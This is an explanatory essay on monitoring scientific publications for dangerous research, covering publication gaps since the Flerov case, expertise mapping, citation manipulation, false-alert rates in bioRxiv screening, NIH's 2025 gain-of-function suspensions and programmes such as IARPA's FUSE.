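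A lower loss also does not show what a model has learned to do. thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, objecting that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. An outsider in mid-2026 might have inferred from a falling loss curve that OpenAI's models were improving unusually fast, but not that they were about to find weaknesses in cryptography.

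Tests of particular abilities can identify the danger as well as the speed of progress, and companies can run them before release. This is how Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses they announced in December. Internal results therefore give the earliest warning of any signal here, but the company decides who hears about them.

Companies have commercial as well as safety reasons for staying silent. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the loss record gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. Twelve days later Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's curve too, while noting that AI companies rarely share such data.

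Outside evaluators can't always publish the evidence they see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up its research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster.

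## Which dangerous research stays out of sight?

AI companies choose how much of their research to publish, but a government can classify a whole subject. A monitor cannot cover unpublished papers, but it might still detect that papers on a subject have stopped appearing, as a Soviet physicist did by hand during the Second World War.

### Georgy Flerov and the missing fission papers

In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union the next year, Flerov joined the armed forces and learned to service military aircraft. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he used his spare moments to follow foreign research on uranium. Articles on the subject had appeared regularly before the war but had since stopped. Flerov concluded that other countries had made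 the work secret because they were building an atomic bomb.

Another clue, the complete lack of American response to the 1940 discovery, was closer to a citation signal, because a major result would normally have attracted replies and citations within months. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, quotes Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet project's leader. Golovin recalled that the lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were working on a bomb.

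Flerov wrote to scientists and officials in 1941 and 1942, and to Stalin in April 1942. The official in charge of science at the State Defence Committee later recalled the letters as an essential factor in the decision to start a weapons programme, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter to him. Some published versions of the letters are distorted, according to the title of a Russian article from 2000.

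Soviet spies had better and earlier information. The first confirmation that Britain had decided to build a bomb came in September 1941, seven months before the letter to Stalin (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). Soviet intelligence also obtained a secret British report saying that a bomb was feasible, according to a review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. Stalin approved new work on uranium in September 1942. The head of the secret police feared that the British documents were a deliberate deception, so the missing papers could at least have served as an independent check.

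### When silence is a signal

Flerov was unusually well placed to interpret the gap. He worked in the field, it had been active, and he already believed a bomb was possible. A program that monitored every topic in science would find many more gaps, without this background for interpreting them.

If a topic averages λ papers a year and they arrive independently, the chance of a year with none is e^(−λ). For a topic with 20 papers a year, that is about two in a billion, so a year without papers needs an explanation. For a topic with three papers a year it is 5%, so about 50 of every 1,000 such topics would have no papers in a given year by chance. If a government classifies a subject before anyone has published on it, there is no drop in publications to notice.

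Individual scientists often stop publishing. Kwiek and Szymula (2024), in *Quantifying Attrition in Science*, followed the publishing careers of scientists in 38 countries. About a third had stopped within five years of their first paper and about half within ten. That averages roughly 7% a year, so if 10,000 new scientists were monitored, about 700 would stop publishing in a typical early year. Publication records do not show the reason, which might be an industry job, teaching, illness or secret work.

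A whole group that stops publishing at once is stronger evidence of secret work, but groups can stop for ordinary reasons. Soviet papers on fission also stopped appearing during the war. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* attributes this to researchers joining the army, while Western papers stopped because of a ban on publication. An American who applied Flerov's reasoning to Soviet journals in early 1942 would have inferred a secret bomb project months before Stalin approved one.

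Slow databases also cause false gaps, because the most recent months always seem to have fewer papers until indexing is complete. A sudden gap is therefore a reason to find out what the scientists are doing now, but it doesn't prove that they have joined a secret programme. It also appears too late to prevent such a programme from starting, because the papers stop only after someone has decided to hide the work.

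### Mapping nuclear expertise

A country that wants a nuclear weapon needs many kinds of specialist, and most of them also publish ordinary research. *Analyzing scientific networks for nuclear capabilities assessment* (Kas, Khadka and colleagues, 2012) uses networks of scientists to study countries' capabilities and their relations with one another. The approach does not require anyone to publish a weapon design, but it measures expertise, which a country with a large civilian nuclear industry will have whether or not it wants a bomb.

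The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep their nuclear commitments, uses similar methods. Tabirian (2015), in *IAEA, PNNL Discuss Analytical Models for Nonproliferation*, reports that the agency's analysts extract authors, titles and affiliations from technical literature and look for clusters of links. The agency can compare the results with the declarations that many states must make about their research on the nuclear fuel cycle. If a laboratory publishes on uranium enrichment but does not appear in its country's declaration, inspectors can ask about the omission.

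A team centred on the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has tried to forecast expertise as well as map it. Horawalavithana, Ayton and colleagues (2023) built a network of scientists, institutions and topics in nuclear science and AI for *Anticipating Technical Expertise and Capability Evolution in Research Communities*. They trained a model on papers published up to 2018 or 2019 and used it to forecast, for 2020 and 2021, who would work with whom, which institutions scientists would work with, and which topics they would publish on.

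For each forecast, the model ranked the true answer against 200 wrong ones chosen at random. The score is the *mean reciprocal rank*, the average of 1/rank over all forecasts. If the true answers to three questions come 1st, 2nd and 10th, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.53. A perfect model scores 1, and random ordering scores about 0.03.

| Forecast | AI | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists who will work together | 0.26 | 0.48 |
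| Scientists and institutions | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Scientists and topics | 0.53 | 0.22 |

All six scores are far better than chance, but ranking the right colleague against 200 random candidates is much easier than searching a whole field. A score of 0.26 is roughly what the model would get if the right colleague always ranked fourth, behind three of the 200 wrong candidates. One of the AI datasets has about 35,600 authors. If the same proportion of them ranked ahead of the right colleague, an analyst would have to check more than 500 names.

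The high nuclear scores also depend heavily on repeated collaborations. About 99% of the nuclear collaborations were between established scientists, and most repeated an earlier one. The team kept only the most prolific authors, which made the network easier to model but removed the newcomers whom someone monitoring weapons programmes might most want to notice. In the Web of Science set, this meant keeping people with at least 20 papers in seven years, which cut the collection from 531,000 papers to 48,000. All the models the team tested did worse on new links between nuclear scientists and institutions than on repeated ones.

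The topic scores are harder to interpret. The paper's summary gives 0.22 for the nuclear field, while its detailed results give 0.89 for one of the two nuclear datasets. Part of the gap may arise because predicting a scientist's next topic is easier than predicting which scientist will next take up a topic. The topics are keywords from a fixed list, so the model cannot forecast a topic that isn't on it.

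The model forecast collaborations within a country more accurately than those across borders. In the nuclear field, it was least accurate on collaborations from China, even though the data included more nuclear scientists from China than from any other country. Horawalavithana and colleagues do not establish why. Names may be part of the reason, since many Chinese authors' names are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet, and a program can easily mistake two people for one, or one for two.

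### Gaps that nobody intended

Monitors also miss a lot of research that its authors published openly, simply because of how databases and search terms work.

**Vocabulary** is one reason research stays out of sight. Biologists had several names for the DNA repeats behind CRISPR before they settled on that acronym in 2002. A search for "CRISPR" misses the earlier papers, and a program that counts words would date the topic to its renaming. The older names would also fade from its counts, which looks like the silence that Flerov noticed. Comparing texts by meaning helps, but a language model trained before a term existed may not link it to the right topic.

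**Language gaps** are harder to fix. In *Learning Global Proliferation Expertise Evolution Using AI-Driven Analytics and Public Information*, Glenski, Ayton and colleagues (2022) write that earlier work on nuclear expertise relied mainly on records in English. They searched nine sources with 638 terms in English, Russian, Korean and Arabic. The list left out Chinese and Persian, even though Iran is the paper's main example of a country to watch. The team also translated its terms from English, so the search could still miss an idea that has a name only in Russian.

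The choice of **database** changes which countries are visible. In Glenski and colleagues' collection, the Scopus records were concentrated in the United States and the Google Scholar records in India and China. Scopus covers papers in all languages, but the European Commission's TIM Dual-use tool can search only those with an English title and abstract (Sevini, Caponetti and colleagues, 2021, *Supporting the Additional Protocol declarations on nuclear research and technology*). ETO's Map of Science leaves out work that appears only in journals based in China. If a monitor that relies on one of these sources sends no alerts about a country, the country may have no research of concern, or the monitor may not cover its journals.

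Adding sources fills some gaps but also brings in irrelevant papers. When Glenski and colleagues removed topics unrelated to nuclear work, their four largest collections shrank by 41% to 78%. Every match from bioRxiv was ordinary biology, so they dropped that source.

The details that make research dangerous may also be **outside the paper**, in a code repository, dataset or supplementary file that most monitors do not read. Databases often ignore references that appear only in a supplement, so papers that build on the same work appear less closely related than they are. Code can also improve after publication, so a program that barely worked when the paper came out may work well two years later, with no new paper for a monitor to find.

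### Citations that mean nothing

A monitor can go wrong because records are missing, but also because some papers and citations do not reflect real scientific interest.

In a *citation ring*, a group of authors or journals agree to cite one another. Suppose ten authors each publish one paper this year, and every paper cites the same ten papers that the group published last year. Each of the 45 pairs of new papers then shares ten references. Under the clustering rule described earlier, with γ = 1.5, each pair adds 8.5 to the score of a cluster containing all ten new papers, for a total of 382.5. The cluster is very tight, and all its papers are new. Ten honest laboratories working on the same narrow problem could produce an identical pattern, so the program cannot distinguish the two cases from the links alone.

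Real citation rings have usually had a mundane motive. In 2013 Thomson Reuters, which then ran Web of Science, suspended the impact factors of four Brazilian journals after finding that the journals had filled articles with references to one another. A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of citations to its recent articles, and Brazil's government was using impact factors to help rate graduate programmes.

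Some papers cite works that don't exist. The publisher Elsevier once made up an article called "The art of writing a scientific article" as a sample for its instructions to authors. Nearly 400 papers in Web of Science had cited it by 2017, when Anne-Wil Harzing, a specialist in research metrics, traced its origin. Most of their authors had probably left the sample in by mistake. A program that links papers by shared references would have linked these papers to each other.

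Language models have made false references more common, because they can write a convincing reference to a paper that doesn't exist. A database may discard the reference, create a record for the nonexistent paper, or link the reference to a real paper with a similar title. A single false reference does little harm to a map of millions of papers, but in a small new topic, two or three false links can determine which cluster a paper is placed in.

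### Papers written by AI

AI-written papers can be correct and important, since AI models now find important results in mathematics and cryptography, but they change what a paper count means. When each paper took a team months of work, 50 papers on a topic showed that many people had committed time to it. If one person can produce that many in a few weeks, the count may reflect only that person's brief effort. Papers drafted by the same model may also cite the same well-known works, which would make unrelated research look connected.

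The volume is already straining preprint servers. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv announced that from 1 October each submitter could post at most two papers a month, which it called a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more thin, narrow papers. Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026) that submissions reached a record 42,152 in October.

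That is a rise of 4.4%, but October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Doubling in two years is about 3% a month, so the limit may have slowed the growth a little, though one month is too short to tell.

For monitoring, the doubling matters more than the limit. A topic that only kept its share of arXiv would have grown by about 41% a year, which would have been exceptional in most fields a few years ago. Measuring shares, as Klavans and colleagues did, removes this general inflation. But if AI-written papers are concentrated in a few subjects, those subjects would gain share without gaining researchers. A slow experimental field could also appear to shrink while its laboratories did as much work as before.

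The limit can also distort the record. A productive laboratory might hold papers back until the next month or post them on another server, which could look like declining interest to anyone monitoring only arXiv.

### What happens when the measure matters

Goodhart's law explains much of this manipulation. It holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Citation counts were a fairly good sign of scientific interest when nothing depended on them. Once they affected jobs and grants, people had a reason to raise them without doing better science.

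Inflating citation counts can take very little effort. Emilio Delgado López-Cózar and two colleagues in Spain tested this by inventing an author and placing six fake documents on a university website. Each document cited 129 papers by the researchers' own group, and Google Scholar counted all 774 citations.

A monitor for dangerous research would give researchers reasons to change how they describe their work. They would benefit from appearing to work on a fast-growing topic if a funder used the monitor to find promising ones, and from appearing ordinary if a regulator used it to select projects for review. A scientist doing harmless work would have a reason to avoid a description they expected to lead to four months of paperwork, so the monitor would slowly lose accuracy even if nobody had anything to hide.

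Some indicators are much harder to distort than others, mainly because they depend on people who gain nothing from the result:

| Indicator | Who can change it | Resistance | When it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | Any author, cheaply with AI | Very low | At once |
| Wording of the abstract | The authors | Low | At once |
| Total citations | The authors and cooperating colleagues | Low | After months or years |
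| Citations from unconnected institutions | Mostly outsiders | Moderate | After months or years |
| Grants awarded by several funders | Funders and their reviewers | Fairly high | Often before the paper |
| Independent replication | Another laboratory, at real cost | High | Usually after years |

The ring of ten authors would have no citations from unconnected institutions, so counting those citations would expose it at once. But this test would also rule out a genuine discovery in its first months, when only the original team is citing it. Replication comes even later, and by then a laboratory has shown that others can repeat the dangerous experiment. Grants are the main exception because they come early and are fairly hard to fake, but they don't cover company research or classified programmes.

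A monitor could also send reviewers a few papers chosen at random, including some that its program had rated harmless. Authors cannot influence a random choice through their wording or citations. Small samples would rarely contain a dangerous paper, but over time they could show whether the program's ratings were drifting from the reviewers' own findings.

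## How many alerts would be false?

Even with complete records and honest authors, most of a monitor's alerts would probably be false. Dangerous papers are rare, so a monitor that wrongly flags even a small share of harmless papers will flag far more of them than dangerous ones.

### A good detector and 26,000 preprints

The bioRxiv screening study covered about 26,000 preprints a year. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 is of real concern, and that a program catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That would be a good program, since CSET's gain-of-function classifier caught about 80% of the papers it was meant to find.

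| | Of real concern | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 23 | 260 | 283 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 25,714 | 25,717 |
| Total | 26 | 25,974 | 26,000 |

Only 23 of the 283 alerts are correct, so precision is about 8% even though recall is 90%. A reviewer reads about eleven false alerts for every true one.

If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless papers that the program flags, then precision is *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When dangerous papers are rare, precision depends as much on the base rate as on the quality of the program. If only 1 preprint in 10,000 were of concern, the same program's precision would fall to about 0.9%.

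The alerts would still be worth having. Someone who read 283 preprints chosen at random would probably find no dangerous ones at all.

### The same program on topics

If a map of 91,000 research clusters, about the size of ETO's Map of Science, contained ten dangerous ones, a program with those error rates would find nine of them and also flag 910 harmless clusters. Precision would be about 1%, and a reviewer who read the first hundred alerts in random order would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding no dangerous clusters.

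Each alert also takes longer to check, because ETO's clusters contain about 3,100 publications on average and a reviewer who receives a correct alert still has to work out which of them matter. The figure of ten dangerous clusters is a guess, but even with 100, precision would be only about 9%.

### What a stricter threshold misses

Flagging only the highest-scoring papers would reduce false alerts. How many dangerous papers this would miss depends on how well the program separates them from harmless ones. If the scores of the two groups form bell curves of equal width, the centres of the curves must be 3.6 standard deviations apart for the program to catch 90% of dangerous papers while flagging 1% of harmless ones. That distance also determines what share of dangerous papers the program would catch at any other threshold.

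| Harmless items flagged | Recall | Preprints: true / false / missed | Precision | Clusters: true / false / missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 23 / 260 / 3 | 8% | 9 / 910 / 1 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 18 / 26 / 8 | 41% | 7 / 91 / 3 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 46% | 12 / 3 / 14 | 82% | 5 / 9 / 5 | 33% |

For preprints, the middle threshold seems like a good compromise because it removes nine-tenths of the false alerts while missing about five more dangerous papers a year. The strictest threshold gives a reviewer very little to read but misses more than half of the dangerous papers. For clusters, even the strictest threshold produces two false alerts for every true one.

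Real scores may not follow bell curves, especially at the extremes, and the strictest setting would be hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a program flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless papers, someone would have to run it on about 30,000 papers known to be harmless without a single flag. The papers that a strict threshold misses are also the ones that look least like dangers the program already recognises, so they may include the most original ones.

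Only one or two of the breakthrough model's 18 signals failed, so a very selective signal can be right most of the time. But nobody knows how many breakthroughs the model missed.

### Five preprints a week

The bioRxiv study's projected total of about 550 flags among the 2,361 preprints that matched the word lists comes to roughly five a week over two years. A specialist who spent an hour on each would need less than one day a week to review them. But if every flagged preprint went to a committee that took four months to decide, about 90 cases would be open at any time.

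The program flagged 550 of the 52,713 preprints, or about 1%. If 1 preprint in 1,000 is of real concern, there were about 53 in the two years. Even if the program had flagged all 53, more than 90% of its flags would have been false.

The estimate of 550 assumes that the scored preprints were typical, but Sharma and colleagues chose the 1,000 most recent ones rather than a random sample. If authors posted at a steady rate, these preprints cover only about ten months, and an outbreak in that period could have led to many papers on one virus. Even with a random sample, chance would leave a range of about 500 to 600.

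A flag is also far from proof that research is dangerous. One of the study's criteria is only whether the research involves a pathogen that could spread widely among people. In the example that Sharma and colleagues gave the model, a study of H5N1 scores 5 out of 5 on this criterion because the virus is on a WHO priority list and had infected 70 people in the United States. A study testing a vaccine against H5N1 could score 5 for the same reason. The word lists also include whole groups of viruses, such as the enteroviruses and the morbilliviruses, so an ordinary paper on measles could reach the model.

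Combining criteria would cut the workload sharply. Of the 1,000 preprints, 56 reached the threshold on both a criterion for dual-use research of concern and a criterion for pandemic potential. Flagging only those would produce a little over one alert a week. Requiring practical detail as well would leave 13, or about one every three weeks.

Such a rule could miss papers like the 2001 mousepox paper. Mousepox does not infect people, so the paper would probably not have met the pandemic criteria. It might not even have reached the model, because the word lists do not include mousepox.

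### What human reviewers have found

The base rate of 1 in 1,000 was an assumption. The best evidence for the actual rate comes from journals and funders that have screened the papers and applications they receive for dangerous research and found very little of it.

*Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports how often journals flagged manuscripts for possible biosecurity concerns. After the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) adopted publication guidelines in 2003, its journals sent 3 of a sample of 16,000 manuscripts for extra biosecurity review. Between 2005 and 2008, the Nature Publishing Group identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions as having dual-use potential, and it rejected none of them for that reason.

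| Who or what screened | Papers | Singled out | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASM journals | 16,000 | 3 | 1 in 5,300 |
| Nature Publishing Group | 74,000 | 28 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Language model on bioRxiv | 52,713 | About 550 (projected) | 1 in 96 |

The language model flagged papers at about 55 times the rate the ASM journals did, even though those journals publish only microbiology, where dangerous work should be more common than in biology as a whole. If ASM's rate applied to bioRxiv, about five preprints a year would be of concern, and the program in the worked example would have a precision under 2%. At Nature's rate, about ten preprints a year would be of concern, and precision would be about 3%.

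Other records also show few cases. The Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, identified three grant applications for extra security scrutiny by the end of 2006 and two more between 2009 and early 2014. Harris (2016), a security scholar at the University of Maryland, told a National Academies committee that the US government had asked its biosecurity advisory board, the NSABB, to review only six manuscripts in more than a decade. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey in which about nine of 155 life science journals (5.8%) had reviewed a dual-use study in the previous five years.

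*Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) reports that the ASM journals had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns. Software searches manuscripts for worrying words, and people also assess each one against a set of questions. The editor-in-chief examines anything flagged, sometimes with a committee that includes current and former NSABB members.

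A survey of 127 editors likewise found that none had refused a paper on biosecurity grounds alone. But Nightingale, in *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals*, recalls an editor at a 2008 meeting whose journal had rejected two papers for that reason. One of them described a way to keep standard tests from detecting smallpox, and its author published it elsewhere.

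These figures count what reviewers noticed, so the true rate could be higher. With only three cases, chance alone allows ASM's referral rate to be anywhere from about 1 in 26,000 to 1 in 1,800. There are also several reasons to think that reviewers notice too little:

- Few of them have practice. Harris reports that only 11 of the 127 editors had any experience of biosecurity review.
- They have reasons not to look hard. Researchers want to publish, and committee members may not want to complicate a colleague's project in case the same happens to them.
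- They judge one paper at a time. Most papers add a little to what is already known, so each can look harmless even if the whole line of research is not.
- They usually take the benefits of research for granted, while anyone who sees a risk has to prove it.

Scientists seem to worry more than the formal reviews suggest. In a 2007 survey of American scientists, nearly one in six said they had changed something about their research because of concerns about bioterrorism. Only 16% of those contacted completed the survey, and people who cared about the subject were probably more likely to answer.

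Experts who have studied a paper closely may still disagree on whether an alert about it would be true. The NSABB first recommended withholding details of the two H5N1 papers. In March 2012 it supported publishing revised versions of both, but the vote on one was 12 to 6. Any measured precision therefore depends partly on whose judgement counts as correct.

### Forty suspended projects

A false alert does little harm if someone reads the paper and takes no further action, but it can do much more if it stops the research. In May 2025 a White House executive order required US agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. NIH said it would suspend projects that met the order's definition and end support for those in certain foreign countries.

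Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute listed the projects that might fall under the definition, then removed some they judged did not fit it. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH called that judgement inappropriate and said its principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had ordered the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

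NIH suspended just over 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), an activist research organisation that works on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis among them. Twelve of these came under the part of the definition that covers making a pathogen resistant to treatment or harder to detect. According to the group, researchers in most of the tuberculosis studies were looking for genes that help the bacterium survive antibiotics or escape the immune system, and in some they were trying to weaken it. The group also cites a Washington Post report that Memoli added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies to the suspensions although NIH reviewers had considered them safe. If those reviewers were right, these studies alone would make about a quarter of the suspensions false alerts.

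Tuberculosis is an odd target for a policy about dangerous outbreaks. Huxiu reports that scientists do not usually think it could cause one, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Some of the other suspended projects studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses, and did not use pathogens directly. Treatment Action Group objects mainly to the harm of stopping the work. It says tuberculosis killed 1.3 million people in a year, more than any other single infectious agent.

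In NIH's defence, a first pass meant to miss nothing will always include many harmless projects, and it can make sense to sort them out later. The definition also covers drug resistance for a good reason, since a strain that no drug could treat would be a serious threat. But NIH's staff had already done some of the sorting, and its leadership overruled them and stopped funding every project on the list. A year later, when the government released its new policy, NIH said the 40 projects would stay suspended. In a letter to the White House, Memoli had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

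### One missed agent against many needless reviews

The case for tolerating false alerts is that missed ones can do far more harm. Reading a harmless paper takes an hour, while a pandemic can kill millions of people. According to the new US policy, as quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, there are "clear cases" in which the benefits of research do not outweigh the risks.

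Laboratory accidents could also cause harm. Harris cites the first federal report on incidents with the most tightly controlled pathogens and toxins, which recorded 201 potential releases in American laboratories in 2015. After these incidents, 908 workers received medical assessments or other health services. Nobody became ill and nothing spread outside a laboratory, but a similar accident with an enhanced pandemic virus could start an outbreak.

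Whether the alerts are worth reviewing depends on how likely dangerous preprints are to lead to a pandemic, as some invented numbers show. Suppose each truly dangerous preprint has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a pandemic that kills ten million people, and that a correct alert would prevent it. The 23 true alerts a year would then save about 230 lives on average, or 0.8 for each of the 283 alerts. That would easily justify 283 hours of reading. If the chance were one in a billion, the alerts would save about 0.2 lives a year, and the reviewers might do more good elsewhere. Nobody knows the real probability or can work it out by counting papers.

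The same reasoning can count against stopping research. Suppose a tuberculosis project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a result that cuts deaths from the disease by 1% for a single year. The project would save 13 lives on average, far more than the 0.8 saved by the average alert. On these numbers, it would be right to read every flagged paper but wrong to suspend every flagged project. Most false alerts would concern less valuable research, and a short pause does less harm than a cancellation. Even so, the gap is wide enough that the great harm of missing dangerous research does not justify every possible response to an alert.

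ASM similarly argues that the 2026 policy will make the country less able to respond to future outbreaks. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, suspects that the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, worries about both errors. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) quotes him as saying that the way agencies apply the policy could range "from too permissive to too restrictive".

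False alerts can also make reviewers miss dangerous papers, because people who keep finding nothing start to read less carefully. If reviewers saw eleven harmless papers for every dangerous one and overlooked a third of the dangerous ones, the program would flag 90% of dangerous papers but its reviewers would catch only 60%. A stricter threshold that flagged 70%, with a tenth of the false alerts, would lead to more dangerous papers being caught as long as reviewers stayed alert.

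## Who would check the alerts, and what could they do?

Experts already look for dangerous research without special software, so a program is worth their time only if it finds something they would have missed. Governments have paid for such programs for more than a decade, and a few teams have compared their programs' results with experts' opinions.

### FUSE, the intelligence agencies' attempt

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran FUSE under Dewey Murdick, who later co-wrote the study of cluster growth that used its 25% pass mark. *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) Program* gives the founding hypothesis, that new technologies leave "discernible traces" in public papers and patents. IARPA wanted software that could process these in English and at least two other languages, flag emerging areas and supply evidence for each one. Human analysts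 would then examine those areas in depth.

BAE Systems, a defence company, built a system called ARBITER with FUSE money. It extracts people, institutions, funders and technical terms from papers and patents, along with the relations between them. Some of these relations can indicate how established an idea is. For example, scientists often contrast a new idea with existing work, and do so less as others accept it. A phrase such as "we used X for" suggests that a technology is in practical use. Chinese patents lack the references that citation methods need, but ARBITER can still process their text.

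*ARBITER* (Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues, 2013) describes an early test against specialists' judgements. The specialists considered eight technologies, including cold fusion and tissue engineering. For each five-year period from 1981 to 2010, they judged whether a research community had formed, whether anyone had shown a practical use, and whether scientists were debating the subject. The team used the answers to rank its measurements by how informative they were, but gave no overall score. The test also covered only technologies that someone had already named.

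*Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents*, by Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues, reports a later test that was closer to early warning. The task was to forecast which technical terms would become much more common in patents three years later. For Chinese patents, recall was 0.47 and precision was 0.61. For English patents, the paper gives an "average recall of 0.49 and 0.52", where the second number is presumably precision.

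On FUSE's measure, which equals 1 / (1/P + 1/R − 1) for precision P and recall R, ARBITER scored roughly 34% on English patents and 36% on Chinese ones. Both scores were well above the pass mark, but ARBITER still missed about half of the terms that took off. The best predictor was how fast a term was already spreading, so ARBITER would probably have helped little with a technique that only two laboratories had tried.

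### Weak signals in Europe and Canada

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), which also built TIM Dual-use, publishes lists of "weak signals", very early signs of a new technology. Its analysts find them using text mining, clustering and publication statistics on scientific papers. *Technologies at a very early stage of development* (Eulaerts, Joanny and colleagues, 2019) listed 257. JRC listed 75 individual signals and four clusters of signals for 2020, and 93 signals for 2021. Its *Weak signals in science and technologies 2024* covers 221 emerging technologies.

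The number of signals fell by 71% between the first two reports and has since more than doubled. Science is unlikely to have changed that much, so the length of the list probably depends heavily on how the analysts select signals. Listed technologies are also not necessarily dangerous. A follow-up to the first report found that Europe was vulnerable in 179 of 256 signals.

Canada has approached the problem through defence research. *Early detection of emerging technologies* (2023), from National Research Council Canada and Defence Research and Development Canada, summarises a study of weak signals that E. Wiseman completed in December 2022. The summary covers methods and does not list threats. One method, called convergence, identifies distant fields that have begun to cite each other, a pattern that might have drawn attention to mirror life. Another predicts which links in a network will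 appear next.

According to the summary, companies do much of the research on emerging technologies, and many of these technologies have dual-use applications. The summary does not report how well any of the methods performed against experts. Ebadi, Auger and Gauthier (2022), in *Detecting Emerging Technologies and their Evolution using Deep Learning*, worked on the same problem from within the Canadian government. Alain Auger leads the defence research agency's foresight and risk unit. According to National Research Council Canada's *Defence mechanism*, the aim is to find subtle signals and judge their effect on future security.

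### Do machines find what experts miss?

Horizon scanning is a structured exercise in which experts list and rank developments that may matter later. WHO organised one in which experts from several disciplines considered dual-use concerns over the next two decades. CSER reports that they identified 15 priorities. The JRC's lists are many times longer, but the WHO experts had already judged that each of their topics could cause harm.

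Swanson and colleagues' check of their virus list against a military one seems to be the only published comparison of a machine's list with an expert list of dual-use concerns. The best direct comparisons come from energy research. The European Commission's *TIM Publications* summarises a study of solar, wind, ocean and hydroelectric power that compared text mining with expert reviews. Technologies that experts considered emerging had a 65% chance of appearing among the program's top 300 keywords in one case and a 25% chance in another, depending on the sector and the algorithm. An analyst who read all 300 keywords would therefore still miss many technologies that the experts could have named.

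A second study, on solar power alone, helps explain the misses. Perovskites, a fairly recent but already well-known solar cell material, ranked high. The newest ideas, such as hot-carrier cells, appeared much less often in the literature and so gave weaker signals. That is discouraging for early warning, which depends on finding the newest ideas.

Both studies treated the experts' list as the right answer, so they could not show that the program had found anything the experts missed. A better test would be to store both lists, wait ten years, and count the important developments that appeared only on the program's list. The JRC could try this, because its nuclear staff also collect ideas by hand and sort them in workshops.

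For now, the best argument for using machines is that they can cover far more papers than people can. Probasco and Schoeberl (2024), in *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, tested a way to divide the work between machines and people. They started with 85,643 clusters in CSET's Map of Science and found 34,387 that contained a paper linked to the US Department of Defense. They used this method because a keyword search would have favoured subjects that people already knew about. No panel could have considered all 34,387 clusters, so they filtered them down to at most 20, which they gave to AI researchers to discuss.

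The limit of 20 was a guess about how much a panel could handle. The filters also favoured clusters that other fields cite heavily, but a safety monitor may need to find obscure ones. Probasco and Schoeberl say that data alone cannot predict scientific revolutions, although they cite evidence that forecasts combining data with human judgement generally do better than others.

### From a flag to a formal review

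A sensible review chain would have four steps, with fewer cases and more authority at each one.

1. **Automatic flag.** A program names a paper or topic and gives the reason, such as the sentence that matched a criterion.
2. **Short expert reading.** A specialist spends about an hour on the paper itself and dismisses most flags.
3. **Confidential contact.** If the concern remains, a reviewer asks the authors or their funder about what the paper leaves out, such as how hard the work was and what they plan next.
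4. **Formal review.** A committee with a legal mandate examines the research and recommends whether it should continue, change or stop.

In the United States, legal authority is concentrated in the last two steps:

| Step | Who acts | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic flag | Anyone with a suitable program | No permission needed to read public papers, but no power over the research |
| Short expert reading | Specialists | Advice only |
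| Confidential contact | A reviewer, then the authors or funder | The reviewer can only ask; federally funded scientists must assess their own work and report problems |
| Formal review | The institution's committee, a national board and the funder | The committee assesses, the board recommends and the funder decides |

An existing body, the National Biodefense Science Board, could oversee the expert reading. It has 13 voting members from outside the federal government, and ASPR's *Apply To Become a Part of the National Biodefense Science Board (NBSB)* (2026) lists advice on trends in the life sciences among the board's duties. Its members are unpaid and only have to attend two public meetings a year, so they could set the standards for reading alerts but could hardly read several a week.

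Having someone read each flagged paper before funders are alerted protects scientists as well as reviewers' time. If the program sent its flags straight to funders, an unchecked guess might hold up a grant. With this check, most scientists whose harmless papers were flagged would never hear about it.

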